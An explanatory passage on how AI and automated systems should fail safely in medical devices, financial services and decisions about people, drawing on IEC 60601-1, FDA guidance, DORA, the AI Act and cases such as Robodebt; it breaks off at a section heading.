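IEC 60601-1 distinguishes basic safety from essential performance. Basic safety is freedom from unacceptable risk caused directly by physical hazards, such as electric shock or burns. Essential performance is the performance of a clinical function whose loss, or degradation beyond the manufacturer's limits, would create an unacceptable risk.

A ventilator that has switched itself off is very unlikely to shock or burn anyone, so it still has basic safety. But it has lost its essential performance, because the patient is no longer getting air. Under the concept of essential performance, loss of function is itself a hazard. An engineer who follows IEC 61508 could reach the same conclusion through a hazard analysis, but IEC 60601-1 requires manufacturers to consider whether losing each clinical function would be hazardous.

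The manufacturer first lists the device's clinical functions and sets limits for each, between full performance and total loss. It then estimates the risk to the patient if each function falls outside its limits. If the risk is unacceptable, the function is essential, and the manufacturer must protect it even when a single fault occurs. For a ventilator, delivering breaths is essential, but storing last month's readings probably isn't.

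Whether an AI program is essential depends on the device's fallback. A program that adjusts a ventilator's pressure from breath to breath may not be essential if the ventilator can run safely at a fixed setting, but it would be if the ventilator had no such setting.

Manufacturers set the limits themselves, so a company could choose ones loose enough to make most failures look tolerable. Standards for particular devices reduce this freedom. ISO 80601-2-12, the standard for critical-care ventilators, counts essential performance as preserved if the machine either delivers breaths within the set limits or raises an alarm. An alarm is enough only on the assumption that a trained person is nearby and can ventilate the patient another way. That assumption may be wrong in a private home at night.

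### Fallback modes in closed-loop devices

*Closed-loop* medical devices measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment by themselves. Examples include ventilators that regulate oxygen and anaesthesia machines that respond to brain activity. A sensor takes the measurement, a control algorithm calculates the dose, and an actuator such as a pump delivers it.

The main sources on how these devices should fail are the standard IEC 60601-1-10 and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). Both use the term *fallback mode* for the mode a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal closed-loop operation. The guidance is not binding, but it recommends that manufacturers follow the standard.

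The FDA gives the example of a drug pump whose sensor comes loose. The device can alert the user and continue to deliver the drug at a preset level. It should also display why it changed modes, how much drug it has already given, the patient's recent vital signs and how to fix the problem. Before it returns to automatic control, it should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Otherwise a nurse might give a dose by hand and the device, with no record of it, might give another.

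If the fallback requires a person to act, the manufacturer should consider how quickly that person can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. The ten-second handover in a car raises the same problem, but a clinician may also be out of practice after months of leaving decisions to the machine. The FDA lists this loss of skill among the hazards of automation, along with excessive trust and reduced attention.

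A closed-loop device can also hide the reason a patient needs help. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally and a device keeps increasing the dose of a drug to maintain their blood pressure. The monitor shows normal pressure, so no alarm sounds. When the device reaches its maximum dose or breaks down, the clinician takes over a patient who is much sicker than the readings indicated. The FDA therefore recommends that the device display past and current doses and warn the user if it has stayed at its maximum dose longer than expected.

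Manufacturers can test much of this. The FDA recommends that they simulate sensor noise, lost signals and actuator failures, and verify that users can perform the tasks a fallback requires. In clinical studies, manufacturers should record what users do when the device enters a fallback mode. The device should also log mode changes, so that investigators can use the record after an accident.

The guidance has little on machine learning. Manufacturers should describe the model and its training, and explain how the patients in the training data represent the people who will use the device. For anything more specific, they are told to consult the FDA. In January 2025 the agency published a separate draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, which covers a product's whole life, including how to monitor a model's performance after sale.

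### An insulin pump without its sensor

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. If they get too little insulin, their blood sugar rises and they can develop *ketoacidosis*, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. If they get too much, their blood sugar falls and they may lose consciousness or die. In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin sends glucose readings to a control program, which tells a pump how much insulin to deliver.

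Unlike the guidance, the US rules for these control programs are binding. Under FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), manufacturers must show that "safe therapy is maintained" when a controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when the connection returns. The controller must operate safely when it receives data outside the specified range, and manufacturers must document how their safety measures affect essential performance. The rules don't prescribe a particular response or a time limit.

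A controller that stops receiving glucose readings could keep delivering insulin at the last rate it calculated, suspend delivery, or return to the *basal* rate, the steady background dose that the patient or doctor has programmed. In a simplified example, a woman has a blood glucose level of 220 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), somewhat above the usual target range of 70 to 180. She needs 1 unit of insulin an hour to keep her level steady, and each extra unit lowers it by 50. The sensor fails just after the controller has raised the rate to 3 units an hour to bring her down to 120.

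Insulin takes time to act, so the table shows the level she is heading for, given the insulin she has received or missed so far.

| Response | After 20 minutes | After 1 hour | After 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last rate (3 units an hour) | 187 mg/dL | 120 mg/dL | 20 mg/dL |
| Suspend insulin | 237 mg/dL | 270 mg/dL | 320 mg/dL |
| Return to the basal rate (1 unit an hour) | 220 mg/dL | 220 mg/dL | 220 mg/dL |

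Keeping the last rate gives the best result for the first hour but by far the worst after two hours. A level of 20 can be fatal. Real controllers limit this danger by counting the insulin still active in the body, but they can't check their estimates without new readings.

Suspension causes harm more slowly. Pumps use rapid-acting insulin, whose effect is strongest one to two hours after delivery and mostly gone after about five. Ketoacidosis usually takes several hours to develop after the insulin stops. But pump users have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so a pump that stops at bedtime can cause an emergency by morning.

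The basal rate leaves the woman's blood sugar too high but stable, which gives her time to do a finger-prick test and take an extra dose. It is the safest response in this example because it is the least likely to cause serious harm before she notices the problem. It doesn't provide enough insulin to cover meals, and it can provide too much during exercise.

The Omnipod 5, a wearable insulin pump with its own control program, combines these responses. According to the January 2022 FDA clearance summary, reproduced on the website of the consultancy Innolitics, the program recalculates the dose every five minutes. If it receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it enters a limited mode and delivers no more than the preset basal insulin. Full automatic control resumes when a valid reading arrives.

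The words "no more than" make the basal rate an upper limit. If the program had reduced insulin because the patient's blood sugar was falling, returning to the full basal rate could push blood sugar too low.

In the clinical study that Innolitics describes, 240 people used the system. Three had severe low blood sugar, which the summary doesn't attribute to the system, and one developed ketoacidosis after a suspected problem at the site where insulin enters the body. These results are reassuring for the system as a whole, but they provide little evidence about the limited mode. A basal rate also can't fix the kind of problem suspected in the ketoacidosis case, since no pump setting helps if the insulin doesn't reach the patient.

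Suspending insulin can be the right treatment when a working sensor shows falling blood sugar, but it can be a hazard when the controller has no good data. The FDA has a separate product class for controllers that only suspend and resume delivery. In February 2026 it cleared a Medtronic program for predicted low blood sugar partly under that class (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

A sensor that gives wrong readings is more dangerous than one that goes silent. If it reports 250 when the true level is 100, the data keep arriving, so the 20-minute rule never applies. The value is also within the sensor's measuring range, so an out-of-range check won't catch it. Limits on the total dose can reduce the harm, and the FDA's 2023 guidance recommends considering them. Beyond that, the patient's best protection is to notice that the reading doesn't match how they feel and do a finger-prick test.

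### When a program can decline to answer

Diagnostic software is usually easier to make fail-safe. If a program that looks for bleeding on brain scans receives a blurred image, it can withhold its result and leave the scan to a radiologist. This does the patient little harm as long as a radiologist can read the scan soon.

The program has to show when it has withheld a result. Suppose it red-flags suspected bleeds and moves them to the front of the queue. If it skips a blurred scan without marking it, that scan has no flag and looks just like a healthy one, so it may wait until morning. A label reading "not analysed" would prevent this and take almost no effort to add.

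European Union rules require devices that lay people use to include, where appropriate, a procedure that warns the user if the device has failed to provide a valid result. The design chapter has no equivalent rule for professional devices, although an unmarked gap in a hospital's queue would be hard to reconcile with the duty to reduce risks after a fault.

Withholding results also creates work for someone else. Suppose a family doctor's practice uses a program to screen 100 patients a week for diabetic eye disease and sends those with unreadable images to an eye clinic. The clinic has ten free appointments a week, which is enough if the program rejects four images. If the practice's camera becomes faulty and the program rejects 60, the clinic falls behind by 50 patients every week. Each rejection is safe by itself, but together they delay treatment for people who may be losing their sight.

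A manufacturer therefore can't make diagnostic software safe just by having it decline every difficult case. If a fault stops the program from giving a result, its performance is impaired under section 17.1, even if the immediate risk is low. The manufacturer has to reduce that impairment as far as possible, for example by having the software alert staff at once when a camera needs repair.

### Two laws for the same device

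Medical devices remain directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, unlike machinery. The requirements apply if an AI system is a device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices. (IVDs are in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, which have their own EU regulation.)

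The official guidance on the overlap between the AI Act and EU medical device law is the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, and the EU's AI Board. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that manufacturers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system and technical documentation, as long as these still fully cover both laws. LexisNexis' *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as one topic of the guidance and clinical evaluation as another. A successful clinical trial is therefore unlikely to prove robustness on its own.

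For the insulin controller, many of the same tests could provide evidence for both section 17.1 and Article 15(4) of the AI Act. The manufacturer could cut the sensor signal, show that the pump returns to a basal rate and check that users respond correctly. But Article 15(4) also covers errors and inconsistencies when nothing has broken, so the manufacturer would need further evidence of how the controller handles plausible but wrong readings.

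Article 14 of the AI Act requires a means of interruption where appropriate, whereas the design chapter of the Medical Device Regulation contains no general duty to provide a stop button. On an insulin pump, that button should probably switch off the control program and leave the basal rate running. The patient needs a separate control to stop the insulin itself, and the labels must clearly distinguish the two.

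The Omnibus lets the Commission reduce the overlap. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the Commission can limit the AI Act's scope where product laws already contain specific rules. It can do this through implementing acts, which set detailed rules for applying a law. Taylor Wessing describes the condition as "equivalent obligations" in the product law, and notes that manufacturers must satisfy both laws until the Commission adopts such a limit.

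It should be fairly easy to show that device law and the AI Act are equivalent on risk-management paperwork, but harder to show it for robustness. Device law is stricter when a part fails, because the manufacturer must preserve performance as far as possible, while the AI Act makes backup and fail-safe plans optional. The AI Act is broader when a program makes mistakes without malfunctioning. The Commission could reasonably exempt medical devices from the sentence about backup plans, but exempting them from all of Article 15(4) would leave a gap.

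### The proposed reform

A wider reform of device law, proposed in December 2025, could change this arrangement. The European Commission's *Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2025) would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. Taylor Wessing explains that device law would become the main framework, and the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

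During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament had already tried to move medical devices to Section B of that list, where machinery now is. The Council's position prevailed, so both laws continued to apply. The industry association MedTech Europe responded by calling the device-law revision "the critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns.

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* uses the example of AI-enabled glucose monitors to argue that the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device, so manufacturers should manage it under device law. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which opposes Parliament's plan, warns that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. The organisation doesn't think copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would close the gap.

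MedTech Europe has a good case on sensor failure, because device law already requires manufacturers to deal with it, and a separate assessment under the AI Act might repeat the same tests. Health Action International's concern is stronger for duties beyond device design. If medical devices moved to Section B, hospitals would no longer have a duty under the AI Act to suspend risky systems, as with factories that use robots. Hospitals have other safety duties, but lawmakers would need to decide whether those are enough.

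Parliament's public health committee has approved a version of the proposal that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council adopted its position on 8 December 2026. *Medizinprodukte*, from the German testing companies' association TÜV-Verband, welcomes parts of that position but warns that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements would create safety gaps. The association's members earn money from such checks, though this doesn't make the warning wrong. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, and until they do, manufacturers must prepare to meet both laws by August 2028.

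## Keeping financial services running

Financial law focuses on the services that customers and markets depend on, whereas a ventilator's manufacturer protects the functions of one machine. Its rules are based on the assumption that any program, data centre or supplier behind those services will eventually fail. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, therefore deals mainly with what a bank does after a failure and only briefly with how software should stop.

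### What has to continue

DORA's strictest duties concern *critical or important functions*. Under the European Union's definition, a function qualifies if disrupting it would seriously harm the firm's finances or the continuity of its services, or if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would seriously impair the firm's compliance with financial law. For a retail bank, making payments almost certainly qualifies, but producing the staff newsletter does not.

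Under this definition, whether an AI program supports a critical function depends on how a bank uses it. A fraud-detection model does if a bank uses it to screen every payment before releasing it, but probably doesn't if another bank uses the same model once a quarter to pick old transactions for review.

The firm maps its functions and the systems and suppliers they depend on, then estimates the effect of a severe disruption to each. Article 11 of DORA requires it to have a continuity policy and recovery plans and to test them at least once a year. DORA also requires most firms to keep redundant capacity, whereas Article 15(4) of the AI Act leaves redundancy optional.

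The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), a technical standard, requires recovery plans to specify the conditions for activating and deactivating them, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 ICT response and recovery plans* (2024). For the fraud model, the bank might switch to simple rules when the model fails to return a result within two seconds on one payment in a hundred. The condition for switching back is easier to forget. It matters because simple rules may be adequate for a day, but criminals can learn what gets past them over a month.

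Under Article 12, a firm that restores backup data on its own systems must use systems physically and logically separate from the ones that failed, so that the same fire or virus is less likely to ruin both. The fallback doesn't always have to match the original. Central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds, need a second site, but the European Union lets that site provide only the level of service needed for critical operations, an arrangement engineers call degraded operation.

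### Two hours down, six hours late

Firms set two targets for each function. The *recovery time objective* is how soon the function must work again. The *recovery point objective* is the maximum age of the latest usable copy of the data, which determines how much recent work the firm can lose. The technical standard requires the continuity policy to aim for recovery within both targets (Springlex, 2024).

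Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments a minute. It copies its records every 15 minutes so that a failure erases no more than 15 minutes of them, and it aims to restart within two hours. If the system crashes at 10:14 and the bank restarts it from the 10:00 copy at 12:14, the bank has met both objectives.

However, the bank has lost its records of 14,000 payments, some of which have already arrived. If it resends them all, some people will be paid twice. For this reason, DORA requires checks and reconciliations during recovery, including when a firm rebuilds its data from other parties' records.

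A queue of 120,000 payments has also built up during the two hours. If the restarted system can process 1,500 payments a minute while 1,000 more arrive, the queue shrinks by 500 a minute and takes another four hours to clear. Payments therefore run late until 16:14, six hours after the failure, although the bank's engineers would describe the outage as lasting two hours.

The European Union lets each firm set its own target figures, but the firm must consider how critical the function is and how a disruption could affect the market. The targets must ensure that the firm delivers its agreed level of service even in extreme scenarios.

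### Impact tolerances

UK law sets a limit on disruption to important business services. This limit, called an *impact tolerance*, is the most disruption a firm can tolerate, measured in time and, where relevant, in other ways, such as the number of customers affected. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational Resilience* (2021), banks and insurers must be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe" but "plausible" scenarios. The transition period ended in March 2025. The aim is to protect the wider financial sector as well as individual firms, according to the authority's supervisory statement SS1/21, *Operational resilience* (2021).

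If the bank in the example has set its tolerance at four hours of late payments, it has breached that tolerance even though it met its recovery objective. Clearing the queue takes twice as long as the outage, so the whole disruption lasts three times as long as the outage. To stay within four hours, the bank has to restart within 80 minutes, buy more processing capacity, or find another route for some payments. A recovery objective is a target for a system, and the bank can use its tolerance to check whether that target is good enough.

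A firm can also stay within its impact tolerance while the fraud model is off, as long as simple rules keep payments moving safely. Impact tolerances therefore suit AI systems, which are often easier to do without than to repair quickly.

Tolerances for disruption work less well when an AI system gives wrong answers. If a model starts blocking 2% of genuine payments, the payment service is still running, so a tolerance measured only in hours may never be breached. A bank that uses AI would do better to set a second limit, such as a maximum number of customers wrongly blocked in a day.

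### When the model belongs to someone else

Many firms send requests over the internet to a model hosted by a supplier instead of running their own. DORA regulates outside suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT) services, meaning digital and data services provided on an ongoing basis. A hosted model clearly fits that description.

BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, has applied the law to AI in more detail than most. Its *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), a non-binding guide to ICT risks when financial firms use AI, treats the model as a software asset. Under the guide, firms should include AI systems in their continuity planning according to how critical each system is, with recovery times and recovery points.

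BaFin notes that when a firm uses a model through a supplier's interface, the supplier usually handles the backups. Those backups help the supplier keep its model running, but they don't help the firm if the supplier itself fails. Under DORA, the firm remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations, whatever it has outsourced.

An outage is the simplest case to plan for. The request fails, the bank's software notices, and simple rules take over.

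A supplier can also withdraw a model because it retires an old version, goes bankrupt or falls out with the customer. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf said that Anthropic had cut off most of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. A bank using a model for a critical function should be better protected because DORA requires its contract to include minimum notice periods and an adequate transition period, although the contract is of limited use if the supplier goes bankrupt.

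The hardest case is a model that changes while the service stays up. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure bugs that had made its Claude models give worse answers for several weeks. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic's own tests had not caught the problem, and because the models kept their names and kept responding, a backup plan triggered by an outage would not have started.

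DORA anticipates this kind of failure. It calls for continuity tests that consider scenarios in which the quality of a critical function "deteriorates to an unacceptable level", and a firm's plans for leaving a supplier must also allow for declining quality. BaFin adds that firms should consider changes such as retraining before they sign a contract, even if the supplier makes every change itself. A bank can ask for a fixed version of the model and advance notice of updates. Neither would have prevented Anthropic's bugs, which were in the systems that run the models, so the bank also needs its own way to detect a drop in quality.

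### A spare model is not a copy

A bank can check a restored database line by line against other records, but it can't check a replacement model this way. Even a better model will give different answers, and everything the bank has built around the old model was designed for the old answers.

Suppose the fraud model scores each payment from 0 to 100, and the bank holds anything above 80 for a person to check. Of 1,000 payments a minute, the old model scores ten above 80, and the staff can check twelve a minute. The replacement ranks payments by risk just as well but gives higher scores, so it scores 30 above 80. The backlog then grows by 18 payments a minute, or more than 1,000 an hour.

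The bank could raise the threshold until only ten payments exceed it, but it would have to test the new model on past cases to know how much fraud this lets through. Even if the old and new models each catch 90% of fraud, they may miss different kinds, and the bank's other controls may be good at catching only the kind the old model missed. Testing the new model, known as *revalidation*, can take weeks.

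Language models tie the bank to its supplier in further ways. If the bank uses one to read customers' fraud reports, its staff will have adjusted the instructions, or prompts, until that model handled the reports well. They may also have connected it to tools, such as a program that freezes a card, in a format specific to that supplier. Given the same prompts, another model might freeze a card when the first would have asked the customer a question.

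Article 28(8) of DORA requires firms to have *exit strategies* for ICT services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, weakening its compliance or harming the continuity and quality of its services to clients. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to transfer the service to another supplier or bring it in-house. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the German guide, lists the portability of models and data among the points to settle in the contract.

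BaFin recommends that firms clarify, before signing a contract, the formats in which they can export models and training data, and that they regularly store copies independently of the cloud provider. This works for a model the bank trained itself, but mostly not for a proprietary language model, because the supplier is very unlikely to hand it over. The bank can still keep its prompts, its own training examples, its records of past decisions and a set of test cases, and use them to validate a second model before it needs one.

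A bank could also keep an open model, whose files anyone may download, on its own computers, so that no supplier can withdraw or change it. But BaFin notes that a firm running AI in-house bears all the risks of maintenance, needs staff with the right skills and can't expand capacity without buying hardware. Using models from several suppliers also reduces dependence, but takes more work to operate and maintain.

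Timing matters as much as the choice of replacement. If revalidating a second model takes three weeks and the bank can tolerate only four hours of disruption, it cannot rely on that model as a fallback during an outage. The bank needs simple rules or extra staff for the first few hours, and the second model for the months after. An exit plan that names only an alternative supplier covers the later period but not the first few hours.

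### One cloud, many banks

On 20 October 2025, a fault at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) site in Virginia disrupted websites around the world. According to Amazon, two automated programs were updating the internet address of an important database service at the same time. One deleted the settings that the other had just applied, which left the address blank. The database was intact, but other programs couldn't connect to it. Amazon restored the address after about three hours, but some of its services took around 15 hours to recover fully.

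Customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in the UK had trouble reaching their accounts. The US trading apps Coinbase and Robinhood had outages, as did the AI search company Perplexity, whose chief executive blamed AWS.

The initial fault did not require anyone to restore lost data, so a recent backup was no use to a bank that could run it only where the fault occurred. As Perplexity's outage suggests, a bank that signs up two AI companies so that one can replace the other may also find that both depend on the same cloud. DORA requires firms to consider, before signing a contract, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether they would be relying on several contracts with "closely connected" suppliers. Two AI companies that only rent from the same cloud may not count as closely connected, so the separate duty to assess chains of subcontractors is the better way to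 find a shared cloud provider.

A bank can reduce its own dependence on AI suppliers but has little control over how much other firms depend on them. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a third of the AI uses that UK financial firms reported came from outside suppliers. The three most common suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that reliance on a few AI suppliers could lead to disruption at many firms at once, especially if they couldn't switch quickly.

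The EU now supervises some suppliers directly. In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities named 19 companies in their first list of critical ICT providers under DORA. The list includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all offer AI models through their clouds, but not specialist model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The supervisors can inspect a listed company, make recommendations and fine it for refusing to cooperate. If the company ignores their recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend its services. That threat is credible only if the firms have working exit plans, because without them a suspension would cause the disruption the authorities want to prevent.

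The UK has a similar regime, in force since January 2025, but the Treasury has to decide which suppliers it covers. In a January 2026 report on AI in finance, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any. The committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and asked regulators to run stress tests based on AI failures. The AWS outage supports the case for designation, although designation alone would not have fixed the blank address that caused it.

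### What supervisors have added for AI

Supervisors have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions, as Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* reports. The authority saw no immediate need for new guidelines and planned to work on a common supervisory approach in 2026 and 2027.

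That finding is correct but incomplete. A bank that has to suspend a high-risk model under the AI Act can comply with both laws only if it already has a fallback.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued separate guidelines in October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. The guidelines on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over the AI life cycle take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

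CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) notes that firms will be accountable for the AI in their services even if a third party develops or operates it. The 2025 consultation draft also covered concentration risk and contingency planning. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* describes proposed contract clauses that would require suppliers to notify a firm when they introduce AI. Exit plans tend to miss AI that suppliers add without notice, because a firm can't plan to replace a model it doesn't know it is using. Tan reports that the authority intends to consult again in 2027 on AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions.

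As a simpler precaution, BaFin gives the example of restricting the use of language models in systems that support critical or important functions. The robot manufacturer did much the same by leaving the emergency stop to a laser scanner. With the restriction, the bank loses some of the model's benefits but needs a much shorter backup plan.

### Continuing with a faulty model

A law that rewards continuity might encourage firms to keep a bad model running. Suppose an update makes a fraud model block 2% of genuine payments, up from 0.5%. If the manager switches it off, payments stop for 20 minutes while the simple backup rules start up, and everyone notices. If the manager leaves it on, an extra 15 customers a minute have a payment blocked, and each probably thinks it is an isolated mistake. Under DORA, the length of an interruption is one of the criteria for deciding whether an incident is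 serious, and firms must respond to incidents in a way that "prioritises the resumption of activities".

The same sentence also requires them to limit the damage, and other provisions require firms to be able to stop activity. Firms must have plans to contain an incident and prevent further harm, and they must design their network connections so that they can cut them instantly to keep a problem from spreading. Trading firms also have their kill functions. Activating a backup must not put data at risk of being wrongly altered or corrupted, and firms must check the data's integrity as they recover. So a bank can't restart its payment system on corrupted records just to meet a two-hour target.

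This is a good answer for corrupted data, but it doesn't fully address the fraud model. If the model wrongly flags a pensioner's rent as suspicious and the bank accurately records the blocked payment, the data's integrity is intact. BaFin points out that DORA protects integrity but has no rules on other aspects of data quality, such as accuracy or representativeness.

Other parts of DORA are more helpful. DORA defines digital operational resilience in terms of the continued provision of financial services "and their quality", and a function can be critical because of what would happen if it worked defectively. A bank that knowingly left the faulty model on could not claim that DORA required it to. But DORA doesn't specify how many wrong answers amount to a failure. The pensioner can't rely on the AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system either, because it covers only high-risk systems and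 the Act doesn't classify financial fraud detection as high-risk.

The decision therefore depends on limits the bank sets for itself. These fit naturally in the recovery plan, which already has to specify when it takes effect. A bank could specify that simple rules replace the model if it blocks more than 1% of genuine payments for ten minutes, and a supervisor could ask to see that figure. With a written limit, the manager no longer has to choose between a visible interruption and a hidden one while customers are waiting.

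## Systems that make decisions about people

When a bank replaces its fraud model with simple rules, payments keep moving. The right fallback is less clear when the halted system decides who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare benefit or a visa. The AI Act lists systems in all four areas as high-risk. Applicants still need an answer while the system is halted, and if someone loses a home or a job because of the halt, it is hard to call that a safe state.

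### Debts and applications

Whether doing nothing is safe depends on who started the procedure. Until 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme comparing the income that welfare recipients reported every two weeks with an average of their annual income from tax records. The scheme treated any gap as a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Averaging gave wrong results for anyone whose earnings varied during the year, and the scheme was unlawful. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$721 million on 470,000 debts.

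Officials could have stopped Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, on any day without harming any recipient. At worst, the government would have collected some genuine debts later. A program that accuses people of fraud can be halted safely for the same reason.

Halting a system is much less safe for someone who has applied for something. A tenant who has asked for help with the rent gets no money while the system is off, so something has to replace the system. The usual answer is to have a person decide instead, which was also one form of the "fallback plan" in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. This makes a halt safe only if trained staff are available, their decisions are no worse than the system's, they can handle the volume, and the delay does little harm.

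### Whether trained staff will be there

Organisations often buy these systems to employ fewer people. Michigan laid off roughly a third of its unemployment agency's staff around 2013, when it introduced MiDAS, a program to detect benefit fraud. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that HSBC is considering about 20,000 job cuts and that Standard Chartered plans to eliminate more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. The same article reports that an official at the European Banking Authority wants people to check AI credit assessments at several points in the process, not just at the end.

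Those plans may not go ahead. A representative of Europe's banks told Insurance Journal that labour shortages and strong unions may lead banks to retrain staff rather than cut jobs. But a bank that keeps its loan officers as AI supervisors still has to ask whether they could assess an application without the AI.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors, so other changes may explain part of the drop. It also measured a visual skill, which may fade differently from the ability to read a payslip.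 Still, the drop appeared within months, so a bank shouldn't assume that its staff will keep their skills for years.

Staff who handle the applications a model can't decide get some practice, but they see only unusual cases and may lose their sense of what an ordinary application looks like.

### Whether people decide as well

Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams ran a randomised experiment in US car lending and found that loans approved by an algorithm were 10.2% more profitable than those approved by people and had 6.8% lower default rates. In hiring, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found in 2018 that managers who often overruled a job test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Human decisions can also depend heavily on who makes them. A 2007 study of US asylum cases, *Refugee Roulette*, found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and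 another to 88%.

These studies compare people with systems that worked. But when a bank halts a model because it has stopped working, even mediocre human decisions may be an improvement. Michigan later reviewed the fraud findings from the MiDAS years and found that about 85% of those the program had made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which staff had played some part. Thousands of people were still wrongly accused in the cases involving staff.

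One reason may be that people who review a program's output are not deciding independently. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for manual checks. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who did the checks were not told why an application had scored high. An official in that position may reasonably assume there is a good reason for the score. During a halt, staff should therefore work from the original application without seeing the suspect score.

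### Whether delay does little harm

Delay matters little to someone refinancing a car loan at a slightly better rate. But a delay can mean that a house buyer loses the house to another offer, or that a foreign worker loses a job when a permit expires.

Benefits are the clearest case. Britain's National Audit Office found that about a quarter of new claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, were not paid in full on time in 2017. Those payments were four weeks late on average, and local organisations reported increases in rent arrears and food bank use. An AI failure didn't cause these delays, but delays caused by one would harm claimants in the same way.

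### Two thousand applications a day

Suppose a bank receives 2,000 credit applications every working day. Its model decides 1,800 and refers 200 to staff, who can handle at most 300 a day. Then an update makes the model treat parental leave as a permanent loss of income, so it starts rejecting new parents.

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to credit scoring in December 2027, a bank will have to suspend its scoring model as soon as it has reason to think the model endangers applicants' rights. If the bank receives 2,000 applications a day and its staff can decide 300 without the model, a suspension on Monday morning will create a backlog that grows by 1,700 a day and reaches 5,100 by Wednesday evening.

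On Thursday the repaired model is back in service and handles its usual share of new applications. The staff again have 200 new applications a day to decide, which leaves them time for 100 from the backlog. If they have to decide the whole backlog themselves, they need 51 working days, more than ten weeks, to recover from a three-day halt.

The bank could let the repaired model process the backlog. Staff would then review only the tenth that the model normally refers to them, about 510 applications, and finish in just over five days. But the bank would first have to be sure that the repair worked, and even then a person should probably decide every application that mentions parental leave.

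DORA also requires a continuity plan if lending is a critical or important function for this bank. Suppose that under the plan, staff assess applications manually and give a decision within two days. The bank tests this once a year with 50 sample applications, which the staff finish by lunchtime. The plan passes the test but fails on the first day of a real halt, when staff have to handle the full volume of applications.

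On Monday morning, the manager must then choose between suspending the model, which breaks the bank's continuity targets, and leaving it on, which breaks the AI Act. The bank can obey both laws only if its fallback has enough capacity. A fallback that is too small also makes the manager less likely to suspend the model, because a manager who expects a ten-week backlog will look for reasons to believe that the model is fine.

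To clear the backlog from a three-day halt within ten working days, the staff would have to handle about 620 applications a day, roughly twice what they can do now. Alternatively, the bank could prepare simple rules for the clear cases. The rules would have to decide 85% of applications for the present staff to keep up with the rest. A supervisor can check either figure, and a continuity test with a full day's applications would show whether it is realistic.

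Consumer law also takes up the staff's time. According to a European Parliament summary, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. Article 18(8), as reproduced by Lawplayer, includes a right to a clear explanation of the assessment. These rights are a good reason to keep loan officers, but the same people must handle both these requests and the backlog.

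### What to do with the applications in the queue

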